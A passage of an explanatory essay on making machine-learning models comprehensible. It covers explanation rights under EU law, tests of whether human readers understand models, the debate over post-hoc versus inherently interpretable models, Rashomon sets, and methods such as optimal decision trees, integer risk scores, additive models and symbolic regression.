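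The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and it is less clear whether anyone can rely on it before the rules defining high-risk systems apply.

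An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

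Under this ruling, a bank could give an applicant a complete and accurate 60-leaf tree and still fail to explain the decision in a form she could use. The task the Court suggests resembles the counterfactual questions in the officers' test. But neither the judgment nor the AI Act sets a pass mark or specifies how many applicants must succeed, so a company can't use them to calculate whether it complies.

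### Trying the standard on hard cases

Suppose a search produces a model for adjusting insulin doses, and 90% of endocrinologists but almost no patients can predict what it will recommend. The model is comprehensible to the specialists but not to the patients, and there is no further fact about whether it is comprehensible in itself. The specialists' understanding may be enough if they set every dose, but it isn't enough if patients adjust their own doses at home.

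A developer who tests only expert readers can keep narrowing the group until the model passes. Many baffling models would pass if the only readers were the people who built them. The developer should therefore decide before the search who will have to use, check or contest the model, and test whether those people understand it. Knowing the subject may also not be enough. Ai and colleagues recall that chess experts struggled with a decision tree that an early program had learned for chess endgames, because the tree was so complex.

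When too few readers pass, a developer can simplify the model or train the readers. If two more days of training enabled the loan officers to use the 60-leaf tree, the bank could compare the cost of those days with the value of two points of accuracy. A developer who fixes R too early will miss this option. Applicants can't be expected to take the training, so it helps only with the officers' tasks.

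Training, time and aids can determine whether a person understands a given object. To take an extreme case, if someone sent Isaac Newton a smartphone, he would probably learn almost nothing about how it worked. If he also had the textbooks and design documents that engineers use, he could presumably understand it eventually. Nobody today is born knowing more about smartphones than Newton did, yet some people understand them well by the age of thirty.

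A standard that allowed thirty years of study would exclude hardly anything that humans have ever understood, so it would give a search almost no guidance. "Understanding a smartphone" is also too vague to be a task. One engineer may know the radio and another the processor, and perhaps nobody could explain every part. For artefacts like this, the reader in the formula may have to be a team, as in patent law. The test should then include problems caused by interactions between parts that different members know.

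*Selected techniques for data mining in medicine* (Lavrac, 1999) reports that physicians often disliked short decision trees because they felt that so few symptoms described a patient too poorly to support a decision. Pruning had shortened the trees by removing unreliable branches to improve accuracy on new patients. In a project on the early diagnosis of rheumatic diseases, a specialist found many of the trees "unnatural", even though they were more accurate than medical experts. Researchers encouraged the specialist to put some of the missing branches back. The specialist preferred the larger trees, although they were less accurate than the pruned ones.

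This was one specialist's preference, and Lavrac reports no test of whether the larger trees improved understanding. The preference can't raise C, which counts correct answers. Hase and Bansal found that ratings didn't predict how much explanations helped, which is another reason not to put such preferences directly into the score.

But the complaint may show that the developers had the wrong task in mind. A short tree makes it easy to work out the output, but a doctor checking whether the diagnosis fits a particular patient may look for symptoms that the tree leaves out, and then she has nothing to compare with her own reasoning. Physicians were happier with naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence for and against each diagnosis from all the recorded features, because this seemed close to how they diagnosed patients themselves. A developer could turn the complaint into a new test,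 such as spotting patients for whom the tree is likely to be wrong, and see whether the longer tree does better.

Today, the hardest condition to specify may be which aids the reader can use. A loan officer who can't follow the 60-leaf tree might get 19 out of 20 questions right by asking an AI assistant each one. If the assistant counts as an ordinary aid, C could be close to 1 for that tree. It could also be close to 1 for a neural network with a million weights, as long as the assistant can run the network. The score would then depend almost entirely on the assistant's ability rather than the officer's. But banning every aid would be arbitrary, since the printed copy of the tree and a mathematician's calculator are aids too.

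Michie's ultra-strong criterion suggests letting the assistant teach the officer, then testing her without it. If she still gets 18 right, she has learned something she can use on her own. This is the right test if she will have to explain decisions in person or judge whether the assistant's account makes sense. If she will always have the assistant at work, the bank should instead test the two together and compare their score with the assistant's score alone. If both scores are 19, she adds nothing on those questions, and the bank can't count her as an independent check on the model. Some training methods use a small model in place of the human reader, so a person still has to be tested later.

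The tester can also have the assistant give a false account of some decisions, say five out of 20, while the officer has the tree in front of her. If she catches four of the errors, she is using the assistant to read the tree faster. If she catches none, her high score on the ordinary test came from trusting the assistant.

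## Building comprehensibility in versus explaining afterwards

The loan officer could catch her assistant's false accounts only because she had the tree in front of her. If the bank used a neural network with a million weights, any account of a decision would have to come from a separate tool, and she would have nothing readable to check it against. Post-hoc interpretability means explaining a model in this way, after training that did not aim to make it explainable. A model is inherently interpretable, for a specified set of questions, if its form or training makes its own computation the explanation.

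The seven-leaf tree is inherently interpretable as an account of why an applicant was refused, because the questions on that applicant's path produced the refusal. This would be true even if the search had not taken size into account and had found a small tree by luck. But the tree doesn't show why its questions predict default.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should use inherently interpretable models for decisions such as bail and medical treatment, instead of trying to explain black boxes. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or is a trade secret. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues make a similar case for language models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They work at Guide Labs, which has trained an inherently interpretable language model,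 so they have a stake in the conclusion.

The case for building comprehensibility in has three premises: ordinary training doesn't reward explainable structure, an explanation that differs from the model is sometimes wrong, and equally accurate models can yield contradictory explanations.

### Training that rewards only prediction

Madsen and colleagues attribute the problems with post-hoc methods to the training objective. An ordinary loss rewards only good predictions, not internal parts that match human ideas or sensible behaviour when an input is missing. Post-hoc methods rely on some such structure already existing and try to recover it.

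A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input. Suppose a probe can recover applicants' ages from a loan network with 95% accuracy. The activations contain information about age, but the network may never use it. Madsen and colleagues cite experiments in which probes recovered information accurately even from randomised representations. To find out whether the network relies on age, researchers have to change the age information inside it and see whether its decisions change.

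A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find features in language models that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge or to emotional states. But the autoencoder learns to reconstruct a finished model's activations, and a feature can help with that even if the model doesn't use it in its computation. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features.

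*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with baselines that were partly frozen at random values. When a classifier could use five features at once, the frozen baselines trailed by only 3–8%. A baseline that allowed small adjustments to the dictionary reconstructed the activations about as well as a fully trained autoencoder, and sometimes better. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that the features reflect what the model learned.

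Perturbation tests come closer to what a reader wants to know, because they change an input and measure the effect. The importance of input i is

importance of i = score(all inputs) − score(inputs without i)

where the score is the number the model assigns to its chosen output. The difficulty is deciding what "without" means. Setting an applicant's age to zero asks the network about a newborn borrower. It never saw one in training, so its answer may reveal little about how it uses age for real applicants.

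Other methods use gradients, which measure how the score responds to a tiny change in an input. Suppose a model refuses everyone with an income below £30,000 and approves everyone else. For someone who earns £20,000, the gradient for income is zero, which suggests that income is irrelevant, yet a £15,000 rise would reverse the decision. Language models can also write out their reasoning, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that this text reflects the computation that produced the answer.

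Madsen and colleagues derive two conditions for faithfulness from these failures. The first, agreement, requires an explanation to predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. If an explanation attributes 2.0 points of the score to income but removing income lowers the score by only 0.5, it is off by 1.5. The second, validity, requires the intervention to be of a kind that occurred in training. If the training data regularly included applications with the age blanked out, the model's response to a missing age would be meaningful.

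Their definition of inherent interpretability also requires that the variables in the explanation take part in the computation, that people describe them accurately, and that together they account for at least a stated share of the prediction. A model can meet some of these conditions and fail others. In one of their examples, a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. Readers can use the explanation to predict correctly what happens when someone turns the variable down, but the label misleads them about what the variable contains. An explanation built into a model therefore still needs to be checked.

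The best reply to the first premise is that networks may develop explainable structure even though nothing rewards it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that trained networks contain real structure, so explanations of them can be more than plausible stories. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms inside networks, takes this as its working assumption. Its researchers have found image networks that build a car detector from wheel and window detectors. Biderman and colleagues, who are critical of post-hoc work in general, report a study that found the same high-level mechanisms in language models of different sizes and at different stages of training.

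These findings suggest that useful structure often appears, but Thompson's circuit shows that it may not. Madsen and colleagues accept that each post-hoc method can succeed in principle, and say only that standard training doesn't guarantee it. The premise is therefore a reason to test post-hoc explanations on each new model, but it doesn't show that they fail.

### Explanations that differ from the model

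Rudin writes that separate explanations of a model "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases misstates the model's output on the other 10%, and she concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

Some of these errors are easy to notice. The loan officer can see the model's decision on the application in front of her, so if the explanation implies approval and the model refused, she knows the explanation is wrong. She has no such warning when she uses the explanation to predict a case that nobody has run through the model, or when the explanation matches the model's decision but misstates how the model reached it.

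Rudin's main example of an explanation that may work differently from the original model involves COMPAS, a proprietary system US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to approximate COMPAS, found that the approximation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. The linear model may therefore have given weight to race even if COMPAS did not. Outsiders can't check the formula because it is secret.

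An explanation can also be accurate and still leave out what the reader needs. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, but it doesn't show how the network used them. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) measured how often explanations go wrong on three sets of credit data. It treated each explanation of a favourable prediction as a rule, then checked whether the model also gave favourable predictions to other applicants who fitted the rule. LIME, which approximates a model near one case, had false-positive rates of 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. Explanations taken from the model's own rules had a rate of zero on all three, as expected by construction. LIME's range of rates also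 shows that the size of the problem depends heavily on the data.

Some partial explanations, however, are exact. "This application would have succeeded with £1,000 less debt" can be exactly true of a network with a million weights, and anyone with access can check it by running the network again with the lower debt. Rudin's objections to such statements are fair, but they concern usefulness rather than truth. She argues that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, and that the statements don't help people take account of circumstances outside the data.

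Defenders of post-hoc methods also argue that an approximation can help people even where it is wrong about the mechanism. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) observes that human experts often can't report the process behind their own judgements, yet others rely on their explanations. It cites an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions with accuracy 4.7 percentage points higher when they saw saliency maps than when they saw only the system's output. The maps helped the radiologists follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

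This is good evidence that post-hoc explanations can be better than none, but it includes no comparison with inherently interpretable models, which Rudin recommends instead. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge studies with the opposite result, including one in which explanations made people more likely to defer to a machine and another in which people and AI together did worse with explanations than without. Since each study used its own task and type of explanation, a developer can't assume a new explanation will help without testing it on the people who will use it.

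It can be difficult to tell whether an explanation is wrong. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the same explanation may pass one test of faithfulness and fail another, because researchers' measures of faithfulness have different requirements. This matters in law as well as in research, since US lenders who refuse a loan must give the applicant the principal reasons. A lender who could choose the test after seeing the results could probably find one that its explanation passes.

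*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a model can predict well, and an explanation can be faithful to it, even if the model doesn't work the way the world does. The paper is about post-hoc methods in science, but the point also applies to inherently interpretable models. For example, a short rule list that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for asthma patients would show exactly how it made its predictions, but a doctor could still draw a dangerous conclusion about asthma from it.

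### The Rashomon set

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best:

Rashomon set = every model f in class F with loss(f) ≤ loss(best) + ε

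Suppose tree B, with 14% error, is the best tree available. Tree A, with 16% error, belongs to the Rashomon set if the margin ε is 0.02 but not if it is 0.01. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) instead defines the margin relative to the best loss. A margin of 10% then allows errors up to 15.4% and excludes A, while a margin of 15% allows errors up to 16.1% and includes it. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that researchers also differ on which data they use to define the set, with some measuring performance on the training data and others on data held back from training. A claim about a Rashomon set is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model class, the margin and the data.

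*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) describes the Rashomon ratio, which measures the size of the set as a share of the whole class, using a weighting that the researcher chooses. If 50 of the 1,000 possible trees up to two questions deep came within the margin, and every tree had equal weight, the ratio would be 5%. According to *VAR* (2025), programs can now list every member of the set for decision trees and for generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input. For neural networks, researchers can only sample the set.

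The Rashomon set creates a problem for anyone who explains a single model. Two networks with the same error rate might both refuse the same applicant, one because of her income and the other because of her postcode. The bank deploys whichever network its training run produced, so the reason she is given depends partly on chance. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this research, reports that models in a Rashomon set often give conflicting importance scores to the same inputs. Advice on how to reverse one model's decision also often fails for another model.

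Small trees have this problem too. Two trees in the same Rashomon set can refuse the same applicant for different reasons, though each reason is the true one for its tree. Inherent interpretability makes clear why the model refused her, but not why the bank chose that model. Madsen and colleagues propose using the same list of concepts and the same representation of missing inputs in every training run. This would make explanations from different runs easier to compare, but the runs would still produce different weights, so the explanations could still conflict. With trees, a bank can at least list the near-best candidates and count how many would refuse the applicant because of her income.

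A more serious difficulty for post-hoc work is that one fixed network can have several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate circuit, a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs. Many circuits reproduced the full network's behaviour perfectly on their own. For a single circuit, they also found several consistent ways to interpret its units as logical operations.

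They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for units whose values matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match by altering those values and checking whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and each could be found in more than one place. A researcher who had tried only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

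The network was a toy, but similar trouble appears in larger ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied groups of neurons in language models from three families. To test whether a neuron matters, researchers can set its output to zero or replace it with the neuron's output on a different input. The two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Forcing a neuron to zero may put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, which is the validity problem again.

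Defenders of explaining models afterwards have two replies. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that conflicting importance scores aren't conclusive evidence that two models work differently. This is correct, but it doesn't help someone relying on the scores, because if the models work in the same way, the scores must be misleading about at least one of them. More usefully, Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a network. That seems right for a loan officer who only has to predict decisions, but much less so for a court that needs to know whether a lender used race.

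Rudin argues that the Rashomon set may contain a model that people can understand. Any data set is finite, so it can't single out one best model. On 500 test cases, for instance, an error rate of 14% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a two-point gap between trees A and B could easily be luck. If very many models do about equally well, one of them may be simple. Using the accuracy floor described earlier amounts to searching the Rashomon set for its most comprehensible model.

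But a large set of models may not include a simple one. Reordering the units within a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings, which can make the set look much larger without adding any model that is easier to follow. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of past offences, where she reports that a list of three rules matched the accuracy of COMPAS. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

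She also concedes that interpretable models can take more computing, expertise and analyst time. Because companies can profit from secrecy as well, she suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require companies that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. This is easier to defend, because the reports would help show whether a ban would reduce performance.

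### Building the artefact and its story together

Flint (2020), in *Search versus design*, agrees with most of this but thinks Rudin's goal is too modest. Her models are simple enough to understand on sight, like a hammer. A 3D printer is too complicated for that, but a person can understand it with a good manual. Flint would accept complicated artefacts as long as their makers shape them so that a simple, accurate manual is possible, and write the manual as they go.

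He thinks human engineers design this way, alternating between construction, in which they join parts until something works, and factorisation, in which they rearrange the result into pieces that are easy to describe. A programmer might write a long stretch of code, then move the lines that wait for a server's reply into a separate function with a short note on what it does. Colleagues can then use the function after reading only the note.

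Flint calls the note a helpful story if it is simple and also accurate, in the sense that people who rely on it won't be harmed or surprised. He calls an artefact with a helpful story an abstraction layer. An artefact is comprehensible, by his definition, if it is an abstraction layer made of parts that are themselves comprehensible, with only limited extra construction joining them. A network that tells dogs from cats has a helpful story, since a picture goes in and a label comes out, but nobody knows how to divide it into parts with helpful stories of their own. It therefore fails his definition, though it could meet a reader standard that only required people to be able to operate it.

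Flint describes search as construction without factorisation. He argues that most working programs a computer could generate are tangled, so a search that doesn't look for good structure will very probably return a tangled one. One reader objected that evolution is a kind of search, yet living things are highly modular. Flint replied that modularity is only part of what people need to understand something, since biologists have studied trees for centuries and still don't fully understand them. His argument is conceptual, and his only observations come from about five hours of notes on writing one small program.

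He gives the example of a neural network that has sorted every test list of numbers correctly. The tests only covered lists up to some length and numbers up to some size, so they can't establish what the network does with longer lists or larger numbers. A person who understands a sorting program can argue that it works for every list. Another reader agreed that an ordinary sorting program would be better, but said he would choose the network over a human sorter if it had passed several million tests and future inputs resembled the test inputs. He added that it would be better still to avoid building a system in which a single error is catastrophic. Understanding is therefore most valuable when conditions may change or when a property has to hold without exception.

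Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in a comment on the essay to draw the line differently, by asking whether an artefact works because of the story, as in design, or because of the evaluation, as in search. When an engineer uses a story to decide how to assemble a bridge, the reasoning in the story is part of why the bridge stands. If a computer searches for a model together with a helpful story about it, the model still works only because it scored well. Christiano thought such a model might be about as bad for safety as one with no story.

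Flint was not convinced that the story has to play this role. An air conditioner doesn't run because of its manual, and someone could write a good manual after building it, as long as the manual gives a true account of how the machine works. But he agreed that searching over pairs of artefact and story would not be enough, because search without understanding provides no basis for judging whether a story is true. He thought a better process would build the artefact piece by piece and its story in parallel, but said he didn't know how to automate this.

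His objection is strongest for broad stories about how a whole system works. For a narrow story, the agreement condition provides a partial score. For example, if the story is that income contributed 2.0 points to a decision, a computer can remove income and measure the change. A search could then reject pairs whose stories make false predictions, but it could not reject a story that passes every test in the score and fails elsewhere, as either of the algorithms for "exclusive or" might.

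### Two borderline cases

A post-hoc method for inspecting finished models can also score models during training, and so become part of the training objective. One reader of Flint's essay pointed this out as a gap in his account. Flint discusses an example in which Wu and colleagues trained neural networks on medical tasks with a penalty that favoured networks a decision tree could approximate well. Fitting a tree to a finished network is an ordinary post-hoc method, but here it influenced how the network was trained.

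On one yes-or-no task, the network and its tree agreed on about 85–90% of test cases. Flint was disappointed because the penalty had made the network's outputs resemble a tree's without giving the network a tree's internal structure. In the other 10–15% of cases, the tree gave the opposite answer, so nobody could use it to explain the network's answer.

A network like this falls between the two definitions. It was trained to be explainable, so the tree isn't strictly a post-hoc explanation. The network still isn't inherently interpretable, because it doesn't use the tree to compute its outputs. Putting the tool into the objective can make explanations more accurate, but it also rewards the search for networks that score well with the tool even if they are no easier to understand.

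The other borderline case starts with an already trained model. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose to search for a simpler arrangement of the model's parts that computes the same function. They measure simplicity by the total number of bits needed to describe each part and how the parts connect. They call a rearrangement that lowers this total without changing the function a compressive refinement.

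Their worked example is a small model that takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each part or connection. Describing the model as a single block takes 2,096 bits, for 256 weights and a total of 3 parts and connections. Dividing it into a shared stage, an animal stage and a colour stage reduces this to 1,824 bits, for 208 weights and a total of 10 parts and connections.

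In this version, the colour stage takes an input from the shared stage, although what the model has learned about colour doesn't depend on that input. Cutting the connection removes 8 weights, reduces the total to 1,744 bits, and lets a reader study colour without thinking about animals.

The last step is an improvement for any positive bit lengths, because it removes weights and a connection. Whether going from one block to three stages is an improvement depends on the lengths chosen. If each part or connection took 60 bits, the single block would take 2,228 bits and the divided version 2,264, so the search would keep the block. Freitas's complaint that the choice of code is arbitrary applies here too, and Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding is naive.

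They also accept that a shorter description may be harder for a person to understand. Their parsimony criterion therefore requires the bits saved in describing the model to be at least as many as the extra bits needed to interpret its parts. The number of extra bits depends on what the reader already knows, and they don't measure it. They prove that compression always helps if the code ranks models in the same order as their difficulty for people, but testing whether a given code does so requires experiments with people.

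This work is post-hoc in its timing, since the original training ignored comprehensibility. But if the rearranged model computes exactly the same function, the bank can run it in place of the original. The explanation is then the model itself, as Rudin said a completely faithful explanation would be. If the match is only approximate and the bank keeps running the original, the officer is again reading about a different model from the one making the decisions. She would be better off if the bank switched to the version she can read, provided its decisions are about as accurate.

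## Simplicity as a substitute measure in trees, scores and formulas

People can't test every candidate in a search, so most methods that build in comprehensibility use a proxy, such as the number of leaves in a tree or symbols in a formula. These counts are worth using only if people understand the smaller models better and those models are still accurate enough.

### Trees with a charge for each leaf

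Hu and colleagues minimise the penalised score introduced earlier, error + λ × number of leaves, without scoring most of the candidates. Their algorithm grows trees by splitting leaves, and it marks some leaves of each unfinished tree as final. Every larger tree that grows from the unfinished one keeps the final leaves, along with their mistakes, and has at least as many leaves. No such tree can score below

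lower bound = error in the final leaves + λ × leaves so far

Suppose λ is 0.001 and the best tree so far is tree A, the seven-leaf loan tree, which scores 0.167. The algorithm reaches an unfinished tree with five leaves, whose final leaves already get 1,615 of the 10,000 loans wrong. Its lower bound is 0.1615 + 0.005 = 0.1665, slightly below A's score. But any tree grown from this one needs at least one more leaf, which raises the bound to 0.1675. None of those trees can beat A, so the algorithm discards them all without building any.

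Another bound comes from clashes in the data. If two applicants have identical features and only one repaid, every tree gets one of them wrong. If such clashes guarantee 400 mistakes among the 10,000 loans, no tree can have less than 4% error. When Hu and colleagues tested the contribution of each bound, the extra-leaf rule and the clash rule mattered most by far, cutting the time to find the best tree by a factor of at least 100.

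The penalty also limits the best tree to at most 1/(2λ) leaves, which is 500 at λ = 0.001. Once the search has found tree A, the limit falls to 0.167 / 0.001 = 167, because the penalty alone on a larger tree would exceed A's score.

The algorithm can spend much of its running time proving that no better tree exists. In one test with 12 features, on ProPublica's data about people scored by COMPAS, it had found the best tree after about 5% of the run. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

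Programs such as CART avoid this by working greedily, taking whichever question looks best at each point. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite comparisons in which greedy trees were 1–2 percentage points less accurate than optimal ones on average, and up to 10 points less accurate on some data sets. Their method, SPLIT, considers every combination of questions near the top of the tree and assumes greedy choices further down, where only a few questions remain and a poor one does little harm. It then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. They report that SPLIT is over 100 times faster than the best optimal methods, with a negligible loss in performance.

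### Scorecards with whole-number points

A risk score is a model that a person can run by adding up a few points. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or mini-stroke | 2 |

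A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 means 18.2%. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes has 3 points and a risk of 5.9%. A previous stroke would bring her to 5 points and a risk of 12.5%.

A panel of experts chose the conditions and points for CHADS₂. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, have a computer search for them instead. They minimise

average logistic loss + C₀ × number of conditions with non-zero points

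and allow only whole numbers of points, for example from −5 to 5. The logistic loss is high when the model gave a low probability to what actually happened. C₀ is the largest increase in loss that the designer will accept to remove one condition from the card.

A common shortcut is to fit a model with fractional weights and round them to whole numbers. If three conditions each have a weight of 0.4, each rounds to zero points and none affects the score, although a person with all three has about 3.3 times the odds (e^1.2) of someone with none. Ustun and Rudin warn that rounding can also spoil a scorecard's calibration, so that a stated risk of 10% no longer means that about 10 in 100 such people have the event.

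Their algorithm searches the whole-number cards directly. It approximates the loss with flat surfaces that touch it from below, uses them to quickly calculate a limit on how good any card in a region could be, and discards regions that can't beat the best card found so far. On an artificial data set with 50,000 cases and 20 features, it found a card within 10% of the best possible score in 9 minutes and the best card in 234 minutes.

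A proof that a card is the best possible also helps the designer. A hospital may, for example, limit a card to three age thresholds or allow one condition to appear only alongside another. If the card proven best under those rules still predicts badly, the designer knows the rules are too strict and a longer search won't help.

*FasterRisk* (2022) uses approximate solutions to save time, and aims to produce good cards within a few minutes on a small personal computer. It finds a good model with fractional weights, generates many others that are nearly as good, and converts the weights of each to whole numbers. This produces a large collection of cards, all about as accurate as the best logistic regression with equally few features. A doctor can then choose the card that makes most sense to her from this collection, which is part of the Rashomon set.

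### Additive models and the asthma rule

Risk scores give every condition a fixed number of points. Generalised additive models let the contribution of each input follow a curve:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where b is a constant and each f is a curve for one input. A reader can look at the curve for age without thinking about any other input. Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, describes an extended version that also includes functions of two inputs, which a reader can see as a heat map. The search then minimises

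loss, over all sums of single-input curves and at most K two-input functions

so comprehensibility enters through the form of the model, and the designer sets K. The limit is important because a model with 40 inputs has 40 curves but 780 possible pairs, far too many for anyone to inspect.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues used this kind of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Weld describes several of its 56 curves and heat maps. The predicted risk was low and steady for young adults, rose quickly after 67, jumped at 86, and dropped for patients over 100. Weld suggests that the sudden changes may reflect how aggressively doctors treat very old patients. Asthma lowered the predicted risk, as in Lipton's pneumonia example. Caruana and colleagues attributed this to the more aggressive treatment of asthma patients.

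Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, since those patients would have had the same treatment. The problem was visible because the model had a separate term for asthma. In the 1990s, a program that learned readable rules from the same data had found the same pattern. The researchers decided against using a more accurate neural network on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

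A doctor can correct the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing a curve. This is quick, but other inputs correlated with asthma may still carry part of the pattern. The alternative is to add the missing information, such as whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist, and retrain the model.

### Formulas with a charge for each symbol

Symbolic regression searches for a formula. The designer supplies the ingredients, such as inputs, constants, addition, multiplication and square roots, and the program combines them, often by breeding a population of formulas in much the way Thompson bred circuits. A typical objective is

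error + λ × number of symbols

Suppose the data are the orbits of Earth, Jupiter and Saturn, where a is a planet's distance from the Sun in multiples of Earth's distance and T is the length of its year in Earth years. With λ = 0.01, three candidates compare as follows. The symbol count covers the right-hand side, and the constants c, d and e take the values that fit best.

| Formula | Symbols | Average error | Score |
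|---|---|---|---|
| T = a | 1 | 41% | 0.42 |
| T = a × √a | 4 | 0.02% | 0.04 |
| T = c + a × (d + e × a) | 9 | 0% | 0.09 |

Without the length penalty, the longest formula scores best because it fits all three planets exactly. But it predicts that Neptune's year lasts about 201 Earth years, and the true figure is about 165. With the penalty, the formula with the square root scores best, and it predicts Neptune's year correctly.

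Johannes Kepler published this relation in 1619, and Isaac Newton explained it in 1687. Between those dates, an astronomer could have used the formula to calculate the length of any planet's year without knowing why it held. A short formula makes prediction easy, but counting its symbols doesn't show whether anyone understands why it holds.

The count also depends on which operations the designer allows. With powers, the same relation becomes a^1.5 and has three symbols instead of four. Two searches can therefore rank the same relationships differently because their designers chose different notation. Freitas's complaint about arbitrary codes applies here too.

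### Penalising a network through a tree

All of these methods keep the model itself simple. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, whose tree-like networks appeared earlier as a borderline case, instead keep a full-size neural network and minimise

prediction loss + λ × average path length of a tree that imitates the network

To calculate the path length, Wu and colleagues fit a decision tree to the network's own yes-or-no outputs, prune it, and average the number of questions needed to reach a leaf in each case. If 70% of patients need two questions and 30% need six, the average is 3.2. They prefer this measure to the size of the whole tree because a good tree may need long branches for a few unusual patients and still be quick to use for everyone else.

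Gradient steps need a penalty that changes smoothly with the network's weights. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the imitating tree the same, but occasionally produces a different one. The path length therefore changes in jumps, and its gradient cannot guide training.

Wu and colleagues solve this with a surrogate, a small second network that estimates the path length directly from the main network's weights. At various points in training, they save the main network's weights, fit a tree for each saved set, and measure the tree's true path length. They train the surrogate on these pairs of weights and path lengths, about 100 at a time for the real data sets, and use its smooth estimate as the penalty. Early in training there are few pairs, so they add more from randomly chosen weights. Later they discard old pairs because the main network's weights have changed too much since those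 pairs were saved.

Retraining the surrogate once every 25 passes through the data added little training time. On the speech data, a pass took 2,191 seconds on average, compared with 2,116 seconds for a network with an ordinary penalty. However, *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019), which extends the method to several trees at once, says that optimising even one surrogate can be difficult.

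The networks processed sequences of measurements, such as hourly readings from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and clinic visits by 53,236 people with HIV. Wu and colleagues compared these networks with ones trained with ordinary penalties on the size of the weights. They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

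| Task | Average path length | AUC gain over ordinary penalties | Cases where tree and network agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis outcomes | 2–10 | 0.05–0.1 | 81–93% |
| Stop consonants in speech | 20–30 | 0.05–0.1 | 85% |
| HIV: low immune-cell count | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 | 84% |
| HIV: trouble keeping to treatment | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 | 90% |

These are substantial gains, but the AUC measures the network's predictions, not those of the tree a doctor would follow by hand. A path of 25 questions is also long for a doctor in intensive care to work through.

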